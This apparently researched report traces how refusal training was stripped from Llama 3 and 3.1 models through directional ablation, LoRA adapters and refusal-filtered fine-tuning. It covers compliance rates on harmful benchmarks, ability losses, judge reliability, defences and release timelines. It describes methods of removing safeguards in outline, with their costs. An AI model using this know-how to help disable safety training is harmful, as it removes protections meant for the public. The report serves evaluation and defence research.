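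Adding any of the 11 directions, though, had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and it raised refusals of harmless and harmful requests alike. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more context. Removing directions separated their effects better. Without the safety direction, the models almost never refused on safety grounds, but they still declined 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. The single direction in Arditi and colleagues' title therefore describes safety refusals well, but not everything a model turns down. An owner of an edited model may well see it decline a request it can't carry out, such as booking a flight, and wrongly conclude that the edit failed.

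The finding also varies with the model and the language. Kissane and colleagues stopped refusals in two of their three base models by deleting the direction, but this did not work on the original LLaMA 7B. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) claims that languages share the direction. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested that claim on languages with little training text and found a close match with English only for Belarusian. The direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, was almost at a right angle to the English one at the depth where the researchers measured it, and had almost no effect on English refusals. Bashkir did have a refusal signal, but it peaked in later layers.

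None of these results contradicts the original experiment, which used English requests of the kind that safety training targets. They do give reasons to expect an edit to work unevenly, as the first hobbyists found. But the requests their edited models still refused were mostly violent or otherwise harmful, so a poor estimate of the direction is a more likely explanation than a second mechanism.

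### Adapters on the instruct model

The remaining method also uses training, but it trains far fewer numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning in effect adds a table of changes to the original weights, and that table is the same size as the weights. An adapter replaces the full table with the product of two thin ones. A table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million changes to learn, but multiplying a 1,000-by-10 table by a 10-by-1,000 table produces one of the same size from only 20,000 numbers. The changes can't be arbitrary, because they have to follow a few patterns across the whole table, which is why the technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. According to Volkov, standard uses of LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

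The original weights stay frozen during training, and the method still works if they are compressed to a quarter of their size. This removes most of the memory problem that made ablation attractive for a 70B model, and explains how Volkov could train one on a single processor. His training examples showed the instruct model answering requests that Meta had taught it to refuse. Each example made refusal a little less probable and an answer a little more probable, by the same process Meta had used to teach the refusals.

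A few patterns of change are enough because refusal training did not alter much. Arditi and colleagues cited research suggesting that fine-tuning refines a model's existing mechanisms and shifts its activations towards certain regions, rather than building new mechanisms. *Base LLMs refuse too* supports this for two of its three models, in which Kissane and colleagues found that the chat version used the same refusal direction as the base model, only more strongly. If Meta's training mainly strengthened an existing signal, a small change can weaken it again. Applying this to Llama 3 is an inference, since the base models in that comparison came from other families.

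Ablation can also be written as an adapter. It changes a table of weights by a single column multiplied by a single row, which is the smallest adapter possible, but the maker calculates the change from averages instead of learning it from examples. Volkov also tested representation fine-tuning, a method between ablation and adapter training that learns a small correction to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

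An adapter is also much smaller to distribute than a full model. Volkov put his at under 100 MB, compared with 140 GB for the 70B's weights. The file is useless alone, but anyone with a copy of Meta's model can add it and use it immediately. A site that deleted every altered Llama would still have to deal with these adapters.

Makers can also combine the methods, as Undi95 did by editing Unholy. Training can weaken refusals of requests similar to its examples, whatever directions those refusals depend on, while an edit removes one direction for every request, including those unlike any example. This may be why Undi95 found the combination better than the edit alone.

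## How completely were refusals removed, and at what cost in ability?

Volkov's *Badllama 3* (July 2024) measured both the loss of refusals and the loss of ability. Meta's 8B instruct model answered about 11% of a set of harmful requests, and versions altered by three different methods answered 93% or 94%. Altered versions of the 70B model answered between 87% and 97%, up from 21%. On six tests of general ability, the altered models lost about one point on average, though they usually lost more in arithmetic. Other researchers have since found similar rates of compliance, but their results on lost ability vary much more, from almost nothing to a quarter of a model's arithmetic score.

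### How Volkov ran the test

Volkov began the work as a project for a course on AI alignment. In his summary of 19 June 2024, he reported that removing refusals from the 8B took 30 minutes and cost a few cents, against tens of processor-hours and $200 for the first Badllama paper, on Llama 2. In the full paper, twelve days later, training an adapter took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the 8B, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70B. The newer methods took even less time.

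Volkov presents these times as the end of a steep fall, from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He estimated the 2022 figure by taking the 24 hours that the makers of Alpaca, an early instruction-trained Llama, needed for a 7B model and scaling it up to a 65B one. He chose models of similar ability for each year, so a 65B model represents 2022 and an 8B model represents 2024. Part of the fall therefore comes from small models catching up with much larger old ones, and the rest from better methods.

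Volkov compared adapter training on compressed weights, representation fine-tuning and directional ablation, and ran the same tests on every version and on Meta's original. The harmful requests came from *HarmBench* (2024), a public benchmark whose categories include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, harassment and misinformation. He dropped the requests that come with images, because Llama 3 accepts only text. None of his training data came from the benchmark.

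The paper's category figures almost certainly include the 100 "contextual" requests, which come with background material, although the paper describes leaving them for future work. A rate of 98.21% requires at least 56 requests (55 out of 56), and the same reasoning applied to the other categories gives at least 300 in total, not counting copyright. The benchmark has only 200 standard requests outside copyright. The overall rates of 11% and 21% for the original models come from adding up the results for those 300 requests.

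The benchmark's classifier decided whether each answer counted as a success. It is a version of Llama 2 13B Chat trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts, and each round of training added the cases on which it and GPT-4 had disagreed. For copyright requests, such as a demand for the text of a book, software instead compared the output with the protected text.

| Model | Requests about | Original | Adapter | Representation fine-tuning | Ablation |
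|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | harassment | 0% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| 8B | chemical and biological | 4% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 8B | cybercrime | 18% | 87% | 93% | 94% |
| 8B | copyright | 27% | 17% | 2% | 27% |
| 70B | harassment | 8% | 100% | 88% | 80% |
| 70B | chemical and biological | 7% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| 70B | cybercrime | 39% | 100% | 81% | 99% |
| 70B | copyright | 33% | 32% | 1% | 38% |

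The harassment category has only 25 requests, so the 8B's rise from 0% to 92–96% means it went from answering none to answering 23 or 24. One answer moves that category by four points, and most of the differences between methods within a category are too small to mean much. The three altered 8Bs were effectively tied over all 300 requests, answering 280, 281 and 282. The 70B versions differed meaningfully. The adapter version answered 290 and the ablated version 282, but the representation fine-tuned version answered only 260, mostly because it did worse on cybercrime and misinformation.

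Even gaps of that size might not appear again if the experiment were repeated. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety scores when they made seemingly trivial changes to how they fine-tuned a model, and Volkov gives only one figure for each model and method. His main finding doesn't depend on how the methods rank, though, because every method took both models from refusing most of the requests to answering most of them.

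The original 70B was also less strict than the 8B, answering 39% of the cybercrime requests and 40% of the misinformation requests. A fair part of the altered model's compliance in those two categories was therefore already present in the original.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

An attack success rate counts attempts, so, as Volkov points out, the benchmark records a success even if the malware a model writes doesn't compile. Copyright is the exception, because the model has to remember the text and reproduce it correctly. It is also the one category in which removing refusals barely helped, and the ablated 8B scored exactly the same as the original. Representation fine-tuning cut the copyright score to 1% or 2%, which suggests that it damaged the model's recall or changed the way it answers. The other categories show no sign of either.

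Measuring the quality of harmful answers directly is hard, since it takes an expert to tell a good bomb design from a bad one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by teaching models to refuse harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to treat school mathematics or biology as forbidden, applied eight ways of getting past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

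tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school word problems. Under one attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the first answers, its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. Accuracy after an attack covers only the questions the model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a mistake. This attack's success rate was about the same as that of attacks that did no such damage. Across the eight methods, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced the model's ability.

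Of the eight, further training on ordinary questions and answers is the closest to Volkov's methods, and it left accuracy largely intact in the 8B and 70B. The researchers didn't try it on the 405B because of the cost, and they didn't test ablation. The refusals they removed were also ones they had recently added themselves, which may be easier to remove than those from Meta's long safety training. Still, the result makes it plausible that an altered model keeps its abilities, and that most of the damage comes from attacks that distort the prompt.

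Researchers expected that larger models might lose less ability, but the 405B lost about as much as the 8B. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that, across five more recent models, the loss shrinks as the models grow more capable, although performance on reasoning tasks still suffers.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, used directional ablation on Llama 3 8B, collected its answers to 520 harmful requests and gave the same answers to eight automatic judges. Success rates ranged from 65.8% to 97.1%. The lowest came from OpenAI's moderation service, which classifies each answer without the request that prompted it and has no category for misinformation. Volkov's judge, the HarmBench classifier, gave 90.8%, close to the 94% he reported for his own ablated 8B on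 different requests.

That agreement doesn't show that the judge is right, because nobody labelled the 520 answers by hand. For a different attack, which appends a string of optimised characters to the prompt, one of the researchers labelled 1,040 answers and counted 48 as harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of those and flagged six others. Many of the misses were fake news or fake reviews, so it was too strict about what counted as harmful in that material. *JailbreakBench* (2024), by contrast, found that the classifier called too many answers harmful. It agreed with human labels 78.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 26.8%, but many of its errors were on harmless requests, which Volkov's test didn't contain. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) puts the agreement at 82.5% on HarmBench's own validation set.

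A classifier that is wrong about a fifth of the time can shift a score of 94% considerably, but its errors can't easily explain the change from 11% to 94%, since it scored both models. Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on testing models with harmful requests. Of these, 66 report an attack success rate, but only five contain their own definition of harm, and 23 give none.

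### What the models lost

Volkov tested general ability with shortened versions of six benchmarks from a public ranking of open models. The benchmarks cover school science, everyday common sense, academic knowledge, resistance to popular misconceptions, working out what a pronoun refers to, and arithmetic word problems, and each is scored out of 100.

| Model | Test | Original | Adapter | Representation fine-tuning | Ablation |
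|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | arithmetic | 75.95 | 67.64 | 70.41 | 71.41 |
| 8B | pronouns | 68.21 | 72.70 | 72.47 | 69.72 |
| 8B | average of all six | 66.2 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 64.6 |
| 70B | arithmetic | 91.57 | 86.99 | 83.84 | 92.46 |
| 70B | pronouns | 77.51 | 77.96 | 76.84 | 77.49 |
| 70B | average of all six | 76.6 | 75.9 | 75.2 | 76.4 |

The averages fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points, which is small, and some of that is noise. The 8B's pronoun score rose by 4.5 points with the adapter, and there is no obvious reason why removing refusals should make a model better at pronouns. If chance produced that rise, it could also produce a drop of about four points on one of these shortened tests.

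Arithmetic scores fell in five of the six comparisons, by 4.5 to 8.3 points, and these losses are harder to dismiss. A word problem takes several steps and an error in any of them spoils the answer, so a slight disturbance to the model is more likely to show up there than in a multiple-choice question about facts. The exception was the ablated 70B, which gained 0.9 points. The example answers used in the two training methods may have pulled the model away from the careful working that Meta had trained into it. Ablation avoids that risk, which would explain the 70B's result but not the 4.5 points that the ablated 8B lost.

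In choosing between refusal-free 8B and 70B models, size matters far more than the method used to remove refusals. The lowest-scoring altered 70B scored 83.84 in arithmetic, well above the unaltered 8B.

### How far outsiders could check the work

Volkov listed reproducible evaluations among the project's contributions, and anyone can run the same benchmarks on another altered model. But he kept his training datasets private, so nobody else can retrain the same adapters. Palisade Research's *Badllama-3-8B* page offers the altered 8B only to researchers who request access by email. This is a sensible precaution with such a model, but it leaves readers relying on the paper for the numbers.

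The ablated weights came from other people, so the ablation columns reflect edits that hobbyists or researchers had made by mid-2024 rather than Volkov's own skill with the method. He promised a second version of the paper, but in January 2026 its public record still listed only the version of 1 July 2024, so the contextual requests and the other unfinished parts remain as he left them.

### Later tests of ablation

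Independent work since then has concentrated on ablation. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tested four free tools on 16 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. One tool automatically searches for settings that reduce refusals while changing the model as little as possible. Llama 3.1 8B still refused 24 of 100 harmful requests after this tool was used, a success rate about 18 points below that of Volkov's ablated Llama 3 8B.

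The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Young counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and words such as "illegal", but an edited model often gives a warning and then answers anyway. In a cross-check on 900 answers from edited models, the phrase search counted 72.2% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier counted 95.7%.

The edit also changed Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary behaviour very little. Young measured how far each edited model's predictions for the first word of a reply to harmless prompts had moved from the original's, on a scale where zero means no change and anything under 0.1 counts as excellent. Llama scored 0.056. Two of the eight models measured this way scored above 1.6, and these two also kept the most refusals. Across all eight, models whose predictions had moved further tended to keep more refusals, with a correlation of 0.87.

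The study gives before-and-after ability scores for three models, none of them Llama, and the effect on ability varied greatly with the tool. The automatic search cut the arithmetic score of Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, from 70.89% to 52.08%, while a simpler tool that makes a single pass raised it to 72.40%. Across the three models, the search tool lowered scores by 7.8 points on average, compared with about 0.2 for the two single-pass tools, although nearly all of the search tool's losses came from Yi and one other model. Young ran each combination once and notes that the search used default options, so a different run might not have hurt Yi's score.

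No tool lowered any of the three models' scores on the academic-knowledge and common-sense tests by more than two points. Arithmetic scores again fell the most, which makes it more likely that the losses in Volkov's figures were real.

### Do newer models resist it?

The developer of a newer editing method claimed that ordinary ablation increasingly fails on recent models. The newer method adjusts the weights directly until the model processes harmful requests much as it does harmless ones, without first estimating a refusal direction. Young (2026) tested the claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of older and newer releases, none of them Llama models. Every edit had the same search budget and the same limit on how far the model could drift, and an automatic judge counted refusals on 972 harmful requests.

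The claim held up for one family. After one version of ablation, Ai2's OLMo 2 32B refused 3.6% of the requests and its successor Olmo 3.1 refused 65%. The newer method worked about equally well on both, leaving refusal rates of 13.3% and 10.8%. With that method, the refusal rate rose from 6.1% to 40.4% from the older model to the newer one in Alibaba's Qwen family, but fell from 26.6% to 0.6% in Google's Gemma family. Mistral's newer model was about as easy to edit as its predecessor.

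Repeating the search on the smallest pair with a different random starting point typically changed the refusal rate by 9.4 points, and by 25.2 at most, so only the OLMo result is clearly larger than chance. The fixed search budget also matters, because newer models may take more effort to alter. A version of Olmo 3.1 that someone else had already published refused 0.7% of the requests, while Young's best edit still refused 10.8%. For Qwen's newest model, the figures were 1.4% and 14%. These public versions differed more from the original models than Young's edits did, but their average ability scores stayed within a point of the originals'.

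The 42 edited models in the main comparison changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points on average across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and coding, but some individual losses were much larger. One edit lowered OLMo 2's score on a coding test by about 13 points, and a variant designed for Gemma 4's architecture lowered another score by 53. The limit on drift didn't prevent these losses, because measured drift was unrelated to the loss of ability. A maker who checks only refusals and drift, the two quantities these tools report, could publish a badly damaged model without noticing.

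Young also found that in the four larger pairs, the HarmBench classifier rated 75.1% of the answers the edited models gave when they didn't refuse as harmful. The rest avoided the point, softened it or didn't provide what was asked, but they all count as successes if only refusals are measured. Of the 42 models, 41 also refused fewer harmless requests than before, which many people who download such models say they want.

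Developers can train a model to withstand the edit, at least in part. Young's review of earlier work includes a defence that simulates ablation during training and cut the edit's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. A set of defences designed against harmful fine-tuning did far worse on Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker who tried 96 variants of the edit and kept the best still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% on the undefended model.

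## When did a refusal-free Llama 3.1 405B arrive, and why later?

Nous Research, a startup that trains open models, opened a repository for an "uncensored" 405B on 13 August 2024, 21 days after Meta released Llama 3.1. It launched the model, Hermes 3, two days later. Like Dolphin, Hermes 3 was built from Meta's base model. Altered copies of Meta's 8B and 70B instruct models appeared one day and eleven days after the release, but the 405B instruct model took longer. A hobbyist had altered it by 21 January 2025, though the exact date is uncertain.

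### The dates after 23 July

| Day | Date | Version | Started from | Method | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B | – | – | Meta |
| 1 | 24 July | mlabonne's 8B | instruct | directional ablation | listing |
| 11 | 3 August | mlabonne's 70B | instruct | ablation, added as an adapter | listing |
| 21 | 13 August | Hermes 3 405B, repository opened | base | refusal-filtered fine-tuning | commit history |
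| 23 | 15 August | Hermes 3 8B, 70B and 405B, launch | base | refusal-filtered fine-tuning | news report |
| 24 | 16 August | Hermes 3 70B, edited | Hermes 3 | ablation, added as an adapter | listing |
| 48 | 9 September | Hermes 3 70B, trained again | Hermes 3 | further training | listing |
| 136 | 6 December | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | Meta's licence |
| 141 | 11 December | huihui-ai's Llama 3.3 70B | instruct | directional ablation | listing |
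| 182 at the latest | 21 January 2025 | nicoboss's 405B | instruct | further training | order of forum threads |
| 182 at the latest | 21 January 2025 | nicoboss's Hermes 3 405B | Hermes 3 | further training | order of forum threads |

The dates for the two edited instruct models come from catalogue pages, Featherless' *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abliterated* (2024) and Featherless' *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct lorablated* (2024). The account mlabonne made both models. In spring, the first dated edit of Llama 3 8B took 13 days to appear, and a good edited 70B took 20. By July hobbyists had the tools and some practice, so the shorter times support the view that much of the spring delay was time spent learning the technique.

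Nobody had to wait for the 405B's weights either. Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct* (2024) is a copy of the instruct model that an account other than Meta's uploaded on 24 and 25 July.

The 21-day figure for Hermes 3 comes from the first entry in the commit history of Nous Research's *Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-405B*. That entry contains only a small configuration file that Hugging Face creates with a new repository, so it shows when the repository was created, not when the weights were finished. SiliconANGLE's *Hermes 3, a super-creative version of open-source Llama 3.1 AI model* (2024) reports the public launch on 15 August, so day 23 is the safer date for when outsiders could use the model. The model card, Nous Research's *Hermes 3*, calls it the first "full parameter" fine-tune of the 405B, meaning that training changed every weight. Somebody could have published an adapter earlier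 without contradicting that claim.

The date of the uncensored version of Meta's own 405B instruct model has to be worked out from the order of forum posts. mradermacher, who makes compressed copies of models in bulk, takes requests on a Hugging Face board. In thread 539 of that board, nicoboss announced a version of Hermes 3 405B with further training "to make it uncensored", and expected it to beat "my previous" uncensored version of Meta's 405B instruct model. In thread 561 of the same board, nicoboss announced a much smaller model, which Featherless' *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B Uncensored* (2025) dates to 21 January 2025. Hugging Face numbers threads in the order people open them, so both 405B models existed by then. The version of Meta's instruct model is the older of the two, possibly by months.

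### What it took to train Hermes 3

Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) describe the method in *Hermes 3 Technical Report*. It is essentially Dolphin's method on a larger scale. They collected example conversations, deleted refusals and badly formatted answers, and trained all three sizes of the Llama 3.1 base model on the remaining 390 million or so tokens. They also tried preference training, which helped the 8B a little and the larger models hardly at all, so they published the 405B with only supervised training.

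| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 processors used | 48 | 48 | 128 |
| Processor-hours | 147 | 648 | 2,086 |
| Hours by the clock (by division) | about 3 | 13.5 | about 16 |

Training the 405B took less than a day. At $3 per processor-hour, an assumed but plausible rate for 2024, the run would have cost a little over $6,000, which a startup or a determined group of hobbyists could afford. That figure excludes several failed attempts.

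Memory was a bigger problem than time. The team found that its standard software needed at least seven machines with eight H100s each to train the model. At 80 GB per H100, that is about 4,480 GB of memory, five and a half times what the weights take up at 16 bits. Even then, the team had to keep some of the parameters in the machines' ordinary memory, which it estimated cut training efficiency by 45%. For the final run it used sixteen machines, and it halved the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) because the larger model did better with a lower rate.

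*Unveiling Hermes 3*, an announcement from Lambda, the cloud company that supplied the machines, differs from the technical report in mentioning eight machines and a further stage of reinforcement learning. The technical report is more detailed and comes from the people who did the training, so its numbers are more reliable.

The 21-day gap is a poor measure of how much the model's size slowed anyone down. Nous Research launched the 8B, 70B and 405B versions together, although the 8B needed only three hours of training. The team had begun collecting its data in March, four months before Meta released Llama 3.1, and finished in August. It may have held the launch to finish the data, to finish the 405B, or to announce everything at once.

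### Did Hermes 3 stop refusing?

Nous Research described Hermes 3 as "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable". In the technical report, Teknium and his co-authors argued that safeguards belong in the systems people build around a model, and that refusals trained into the model cut off lines of thought in advance. Hartford had taken the same position on Dolphin, which was a hobby project rather than a company's model. The report contains 17 ability tests and no test of refusals.

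Others soon tried to remove the refusals that remained in Hermes 3. One day after the launch, mlabonne published an edited copy of the 70B, which Featherless' *Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 70B lorablated* (2024) describes as answering questions that the original might refuse. Featherless' *Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 70B Uncensored* (2024) dates another attempt, by further training, to 9 September. nicoboss then further trained the 405B for the same purpose. This effort, especially on a model that large, shows that Hermes 3 still refused some requests, but not how many, because these makers did not publish refusal rates either.

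The nearest measurement is of the next model in the series, a new 405B also built on Llama 3.1. Teknium, Jin and colleagues tested it in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025). They wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer was a refusal. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories (harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide or self-harm), where a refusal earns the point.

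| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.67 |

Because of those three categories, a score of 57.1 doesn't mean the model answered 57.1% of the prompts. If the categories are of equal size, a refusal scores points on about 16 of the 166 prompts, and Hermes 4 answered between 53% and 63% of the others. Without its reasoning step, in which it writes out its thinking before answering, the range is 37% to 48%, and for Meta's model it is 14% to 24%. Hermes 4 is more compliant than Meta's 405B, but it still refused a large share of these requests. Grok 4, a commercial model from Elon Musk's xAI, did not score much lower.

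These results can't be applied to Hermes 3, because although Teknium and colleagues kept a significant part of its data for Hermes 4, most of the Hermes 4 examples were new reasoning exercises. The comparison shows that, a year later, the same company with the same aims and the same 405B starting point could make a model that refuses many requests and still rank it as the most permissive on its list.

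The refusals left in Hermes 3 probably have at least two sources. First, Kissane and colleagues found that base models refuse some harmful requests on their own, and training on 390 million tokens of examples may not have overcome that tendency everywhere. Second, most of the training answers came from other models. A filter that deletes refusals can miss answers that lecture, hedge or change the subject, and a model trained on those answers will learn to do the same.

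The system prompt probably mattered as well. Teknium and colleagues wrote that Hermes 3 tries to adopt the outlook its system prompt describes, and that the 405B does not reliably act as a helpful assistant when the prompt is empty. When asked who it was without a system prompt, the 405B role-played a frightened person who had lost their memory. Nous Research first thought that only the 405B did this, but users reproduced it in the smaller versions, less often as the size decreased. A model this sensitive to its system prompt may refuse a request under one prompt and answer it under another, so two users could disagree about whether it was uncensored.

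Under this report's definition, Hermes 3 405B counts as refusal-free only if we accept its maker's claim. Its training data excluded refusals by design, but no published test shows that it seldom refused. The same is true of nicoboss's two models.

### How good was it?

Lambda claimed in its announcement that Hermes 3 "meets or exceeds" Meta's instruct models. In the technical report's figures, Hermes 3 405B beat Meta's 405B instruct model on nine of 17 tests and lost on eight, some by a large margin.

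| Test | Hermes 3 405B | Meta's 405B instruct | Meta's 70B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance and professional exams | 61.84 | 58.60 | 48.26 |
| Graduate-level science | 44.84 | 42.66 | 40.09 |
| Academic knowledge | 85.02 | 86.14 | 82.27 |
| Academic knowledge, harder version | 54.14 | 63.51 | 52.94 |
| Hardest competition mathematics | 30.85 | 35.98 | 29.24 |

In mathematics and on the harder knowledge test, Hermes 3 405B was only one or two points ahead of Meta's ordinary 70B. mlabonne had already published an ablated copy of that 70B when Hermes 3 came out, and ablation usually reduces a model's ability only slightly. Anyone who wanted a refusal-free model for difficult mathematics therefore gained very little from the extra 335 billion parameters. Hermes 3 had a clearer lead on the exam and science questions.

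The likely cause is that Nous Research, like the Dolphin team, had to work without Meta's instruction training. Only someone who modified Meta's instruction-trained 405B could expect to keep all of its ability.

### Why Meta's own 405B took longer

In *Are you working on uncensoring 405B and lorablating it?*, User8213 asked a maker of edited models on Hugging Face for an ablated 405B "so a uncensored model could finally be out there". The undated reply gave two reasons why none existed.

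The refusal-free 405B came later partly because Meta had never published a Llama 3 model of that size, which ruled out a shortcut available for the smaller models. A hobbyist can save the difference between Llama 3 8B and its ablated copy as an adapter, then add it to Llama 3.1 8B without having to find the refusal direction again. This requires the two models to have weight matrices of the same shape and nearly the same refusal direction, as the two generations apparently did. mlabonne used this method for Llama 3.1 70B, presumably with an adapter made from an edited Llama 3 70B.

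This explains part of the gap between the 70B and the 405B, but not why no one edited the 405B directly. People had edited Llama 3 70B directly in May, when they had no earlier model to borrow from.

The other reason was that Llama 3.1 "seems to have more safety aligned layers" than Llama 3, which would make the edit harder. The reply included no test of this. mlabonne's 8B is evidence against it because it came out a day after the release, although Featherless does not report how often it still refused. Young's later experiment slightly supports it, because an edited Llama 3.1 8B still refused some requests, but he did not run the same test on Llama 3 8B. Neither result concerns the 405B. The claim could be true, but the evidence is too weak to explain a delay of several months.

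Hardware is a better explanation. Making an altered version of the 405B requires at least running it, which takes more than 800 GB of memory at full precision. When Komposter43, in *request awq version*, asked the maker of the altered instruct model for a copy in a particular compressed format, the maker replied that producing it needed 800 GB of memory in one machine, and that the largest machine available had 512 GB. An attempt to use the disk as extra memory froze the computer. The maker then rented a machine with four data-centre processors, but cancelled the job after learning it would take ten hours and cost about $50.

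Fifty dollars is not much money, and cost was not the only obstacle. The maker saw no reason to prefer that format, since mradermacher already offered compressed copies in another one, and would consider making the copy only if Komposter43 had a very good reason to need it. Demand was also low. Even a hobbyist who could alter a 405B model would not spend $50 on one more copy, because so few people were going to run it.

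Very few people had the necessary equipment. In *Meta Llama 3.1 405B i1 GGUF*, mradermacher thanks nicoboss for the use of a "private supercomputer" to make higher-quality compressed copies. When a user asked for copies of Hermes 3 405B on the same Hugging Face board, the reply was that "patience is required". Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* packaged the base model as a program that starts on an ordinary desktop operating system. This saved users from setting up software but did not reduce the memory the model needs.

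One person, nicoboss, made both of the altered 405B models that followed Hermes 3 and also lent mradermacher the machines for compressing others. With so few people able to do the work, the date depended heavily on when one of them had the time and interest. The longest possible delay, 182 days, therefore reflects how many people were trying much more than how strong Meta's refusals were. If a well-funded group had wanted Meta's 405B without its refusals in August 2024, nothing in the record suggests it would have had to wait until winter.

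Memory also limited who could use a refusal-free 405B, unless a company ran the model for them. For a limited time, Lambda offered Hermes 3 405B free through a chat page and an API, using a compressed version that needed about half the memory and fit on one eight-processor server. Users needed only a web browser, but Lambda controlled the service, so they didn't have the independence of a private copy.

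### Llama 3.3 made the size matter less

Meta released Llama 3.3 70B on 6 December 2024. Ollama's *huihui_ai/llama3.3-abliterated*, a page in the model library of a popular program for running models at home, describes the 70B model's performance as similar to that of Llama 3.1 405B. The page offers an edited copy by an account named huihui-ai, which Featherless' *huihui-ai/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) dates to 11 December. People could therefore download an edited model that was supposed to be about as good as Meta's largest, and was less than a fifth of its size, five days after the 70B model's release and 141 days after the 405B's.

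Meta had also changed what it published. Llama 3.3 came only as an instruct model, according to Meta documentation quoted by a user on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. Without a base model, nobody could repeat the Dolphin or Hermes method on it directly. The same user noticed that the model cards of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 listed the same knowledge cutoff, amount of data and training time, and suspected that Meta had given an older base model better instruction training. If so, the base model was already public. Either way, withholding it made no visible difference, because huihui-ai edited the instruct model.

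huihui-ai called its edit "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation" and advised users who didn't get the result they wanted to ask the same question again, which suggests that the model still refused some of the time. The edited copy appeared in five days, but it came with no test of its quality.

The 405B needs much more memory than the 70B. At 16 bits, it takes up about 810 GB, compared with 141 GB for Ollama's *huihui_ai/llama3.3-abliterated:70b-instruct-fp16*. Even at 4 bits, the 405B needs about 203 GB. Ollama's *huihui_ai/llama3.3-abliterated:70b-instruct-q2_K*, a heavily compressed copy of the 70B, is 26 GB. Its format is nominally 2-bit but averages nearly three bits per parameter because it stores some numbers more precisely. This copy is slightly too big for a 24 GB gaming card, but a desktop with 32 GB of memory could run it slowly, with some loss of quality.

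The size of Llama 3.1 405B kept most people from running it without refusals and most hobbyists from altering it. This was a protection only while no smaller model had similar ability, which lasted less than five months. Meta then released one that enthusiasts could run and alter, so nobody had to find a cheaper way to alter the 405B.

It is less certain how similar the two models were, because the Ollama page cites no test for its claim. The Hermes 4 results give some idea of how much size still matters, because Teknium and colleagues gave a 70B and a 405B model the same instruction training. With reasoning switched on, the two Hermes models tied on the harder academic-knowledge test, at 80.7 and 80.6. They were also about equally willing to answer, with refusal scores of 59.5 for the 70B and 57.1 for the 405B. The 405B was well ahead in programming, at 61.4 to 50.5, and on a test of obscure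 facts, at 25.8 to 17.9. The 70B was built on Llama 3.1, so the gap between the 405B and Llama 3.3 may be narrower.

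## How widely were the refusal-free versions downloaded and used?

In late January 2026, Ollama listed 896,000 downloads for Dolphin 2.9, the first working refusal-free Llama 3, and 14.4 million for Meta's own Llama 3. In July 2026, Hugging Face listed only 570 downloads for Hermes 3 405B. These figures cannot show how many people downloaded the models, because both sites count file requests, and software makes many of those automatically. Two surveys found thousands of uncensored models and more than a thousand programs that use them, but neither separates Llama 3 from the other generations of Llama.

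### What Hugging Face counts

Because a model's repository can hold dozens of files, Hugging Face counts requests for only one small file, by default the configuration file, to avoid counting one download several times. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the count includes HEAD requests, in which a program requests information about a file without downloading it. Software that loads models often sends one to check that its saved copy is current, so a person who downloaded a model once may add to the count every time they start it. An automated test that runs on a fresh machine every hour would add about 720 downloads a month to the count.

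Hugging Face's own services have also raised download counts. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user asked why a private model had 11 downloads when its owner had only looked at its page. The user was told that Hugging Face's hosted preview loaded the model in the background, which raised the counter. Hugging Face may have since stopped counting those loads.

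Hugging Face counts downloads differently for GGUF, the file format in which many home users get compressed models. It counts every GGUF file downloaded, and a repository often has the same model at several levels of compression, so someone who copies the whole repository adds one download per file. Hugging Face expects most people to take only one file.

The counter can also miss downloads. A reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains that the count does not rise when a program downloads the weights without the counted file.

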